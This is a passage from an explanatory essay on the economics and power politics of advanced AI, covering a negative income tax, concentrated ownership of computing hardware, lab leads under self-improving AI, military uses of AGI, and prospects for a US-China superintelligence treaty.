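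Unemployment benefits would not help people who kept their jobs at much lower pay. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies, favours a negative income tax, which tops up the incomes of people who earn below a certain level. If that level were $40,000 and the government paid half of the shortfall, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $30,000 in the same job would receive $5,000 a year. The policy would therefore help workers whose wages fell as they do in Imas and colleagues' model. But if wages became a small part of national income, the government would need a new way to fund it, probably by taxing the owners of computing and other capital.

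### Who gains income and power

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, most of the gains will go to people who own computing hardware. Under broad deployment, competition between AI companies would pass some of the benefit to customers through lower prices, but people who owned little would still depend on wages or government support.

Control of computing hardware is already concentrated. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies rent some of it from others, so the firms that control the hardware may not be the ones that earn income from owning it.

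In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that the top three AI labs change places every few months, and asks whether AI that improves itself would end this. It could, because a short lead would put a lab much further ahead. A three-month lead now amounts to three months of progress, but if AI were improving ten times as fast, it would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Rivals could still catch up by stealing or copying the leader's methods.

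Some employees would also gain power for a while, because a lab would have to listen to its researchers as long as it needed them. Once it had automated their work, it could ignore their objections more easily. The same would eventually be true of governments and the soldiers or officials they rely on.

### Why states might put weapons and chips first

A government might use its best AI for military technology, cyber operations and chip design before using it to make consumers richer. Military power is relative, so the second-best air defence may be almost worthless against the best missile, while the second-best AI accountant is still nearly as useful as the best. Chip research is also attractive because, in Davidson and colleagues' growth models, it does the most to make progress accelerate.

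Using AGI for strategic research wouldn't have to leave consumers much worse off. If a country could run ten million copies and assigned 100,000 of them to this research, 99% would still be available for other work. Consumers would lose more if the research experiments used most of the computing power, or if the government kept the best models secret.

Military power also depends on manufacturing. A country that automated only its weapons research might have excellent designs but too few factories, and a rival with worse designs could outproduce it. A government that expects a long contest therefore has good reason to support broad deployment as well. One that expects an intelligence explosion within two years would have much less reason to wait for new factories.

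Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence, partly because such a race would be dangerous. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American lab soon developed a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method for training it. A treaty would also be harder to enforce against research than against new datacentres, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell which copies of an AI are working on the next model.
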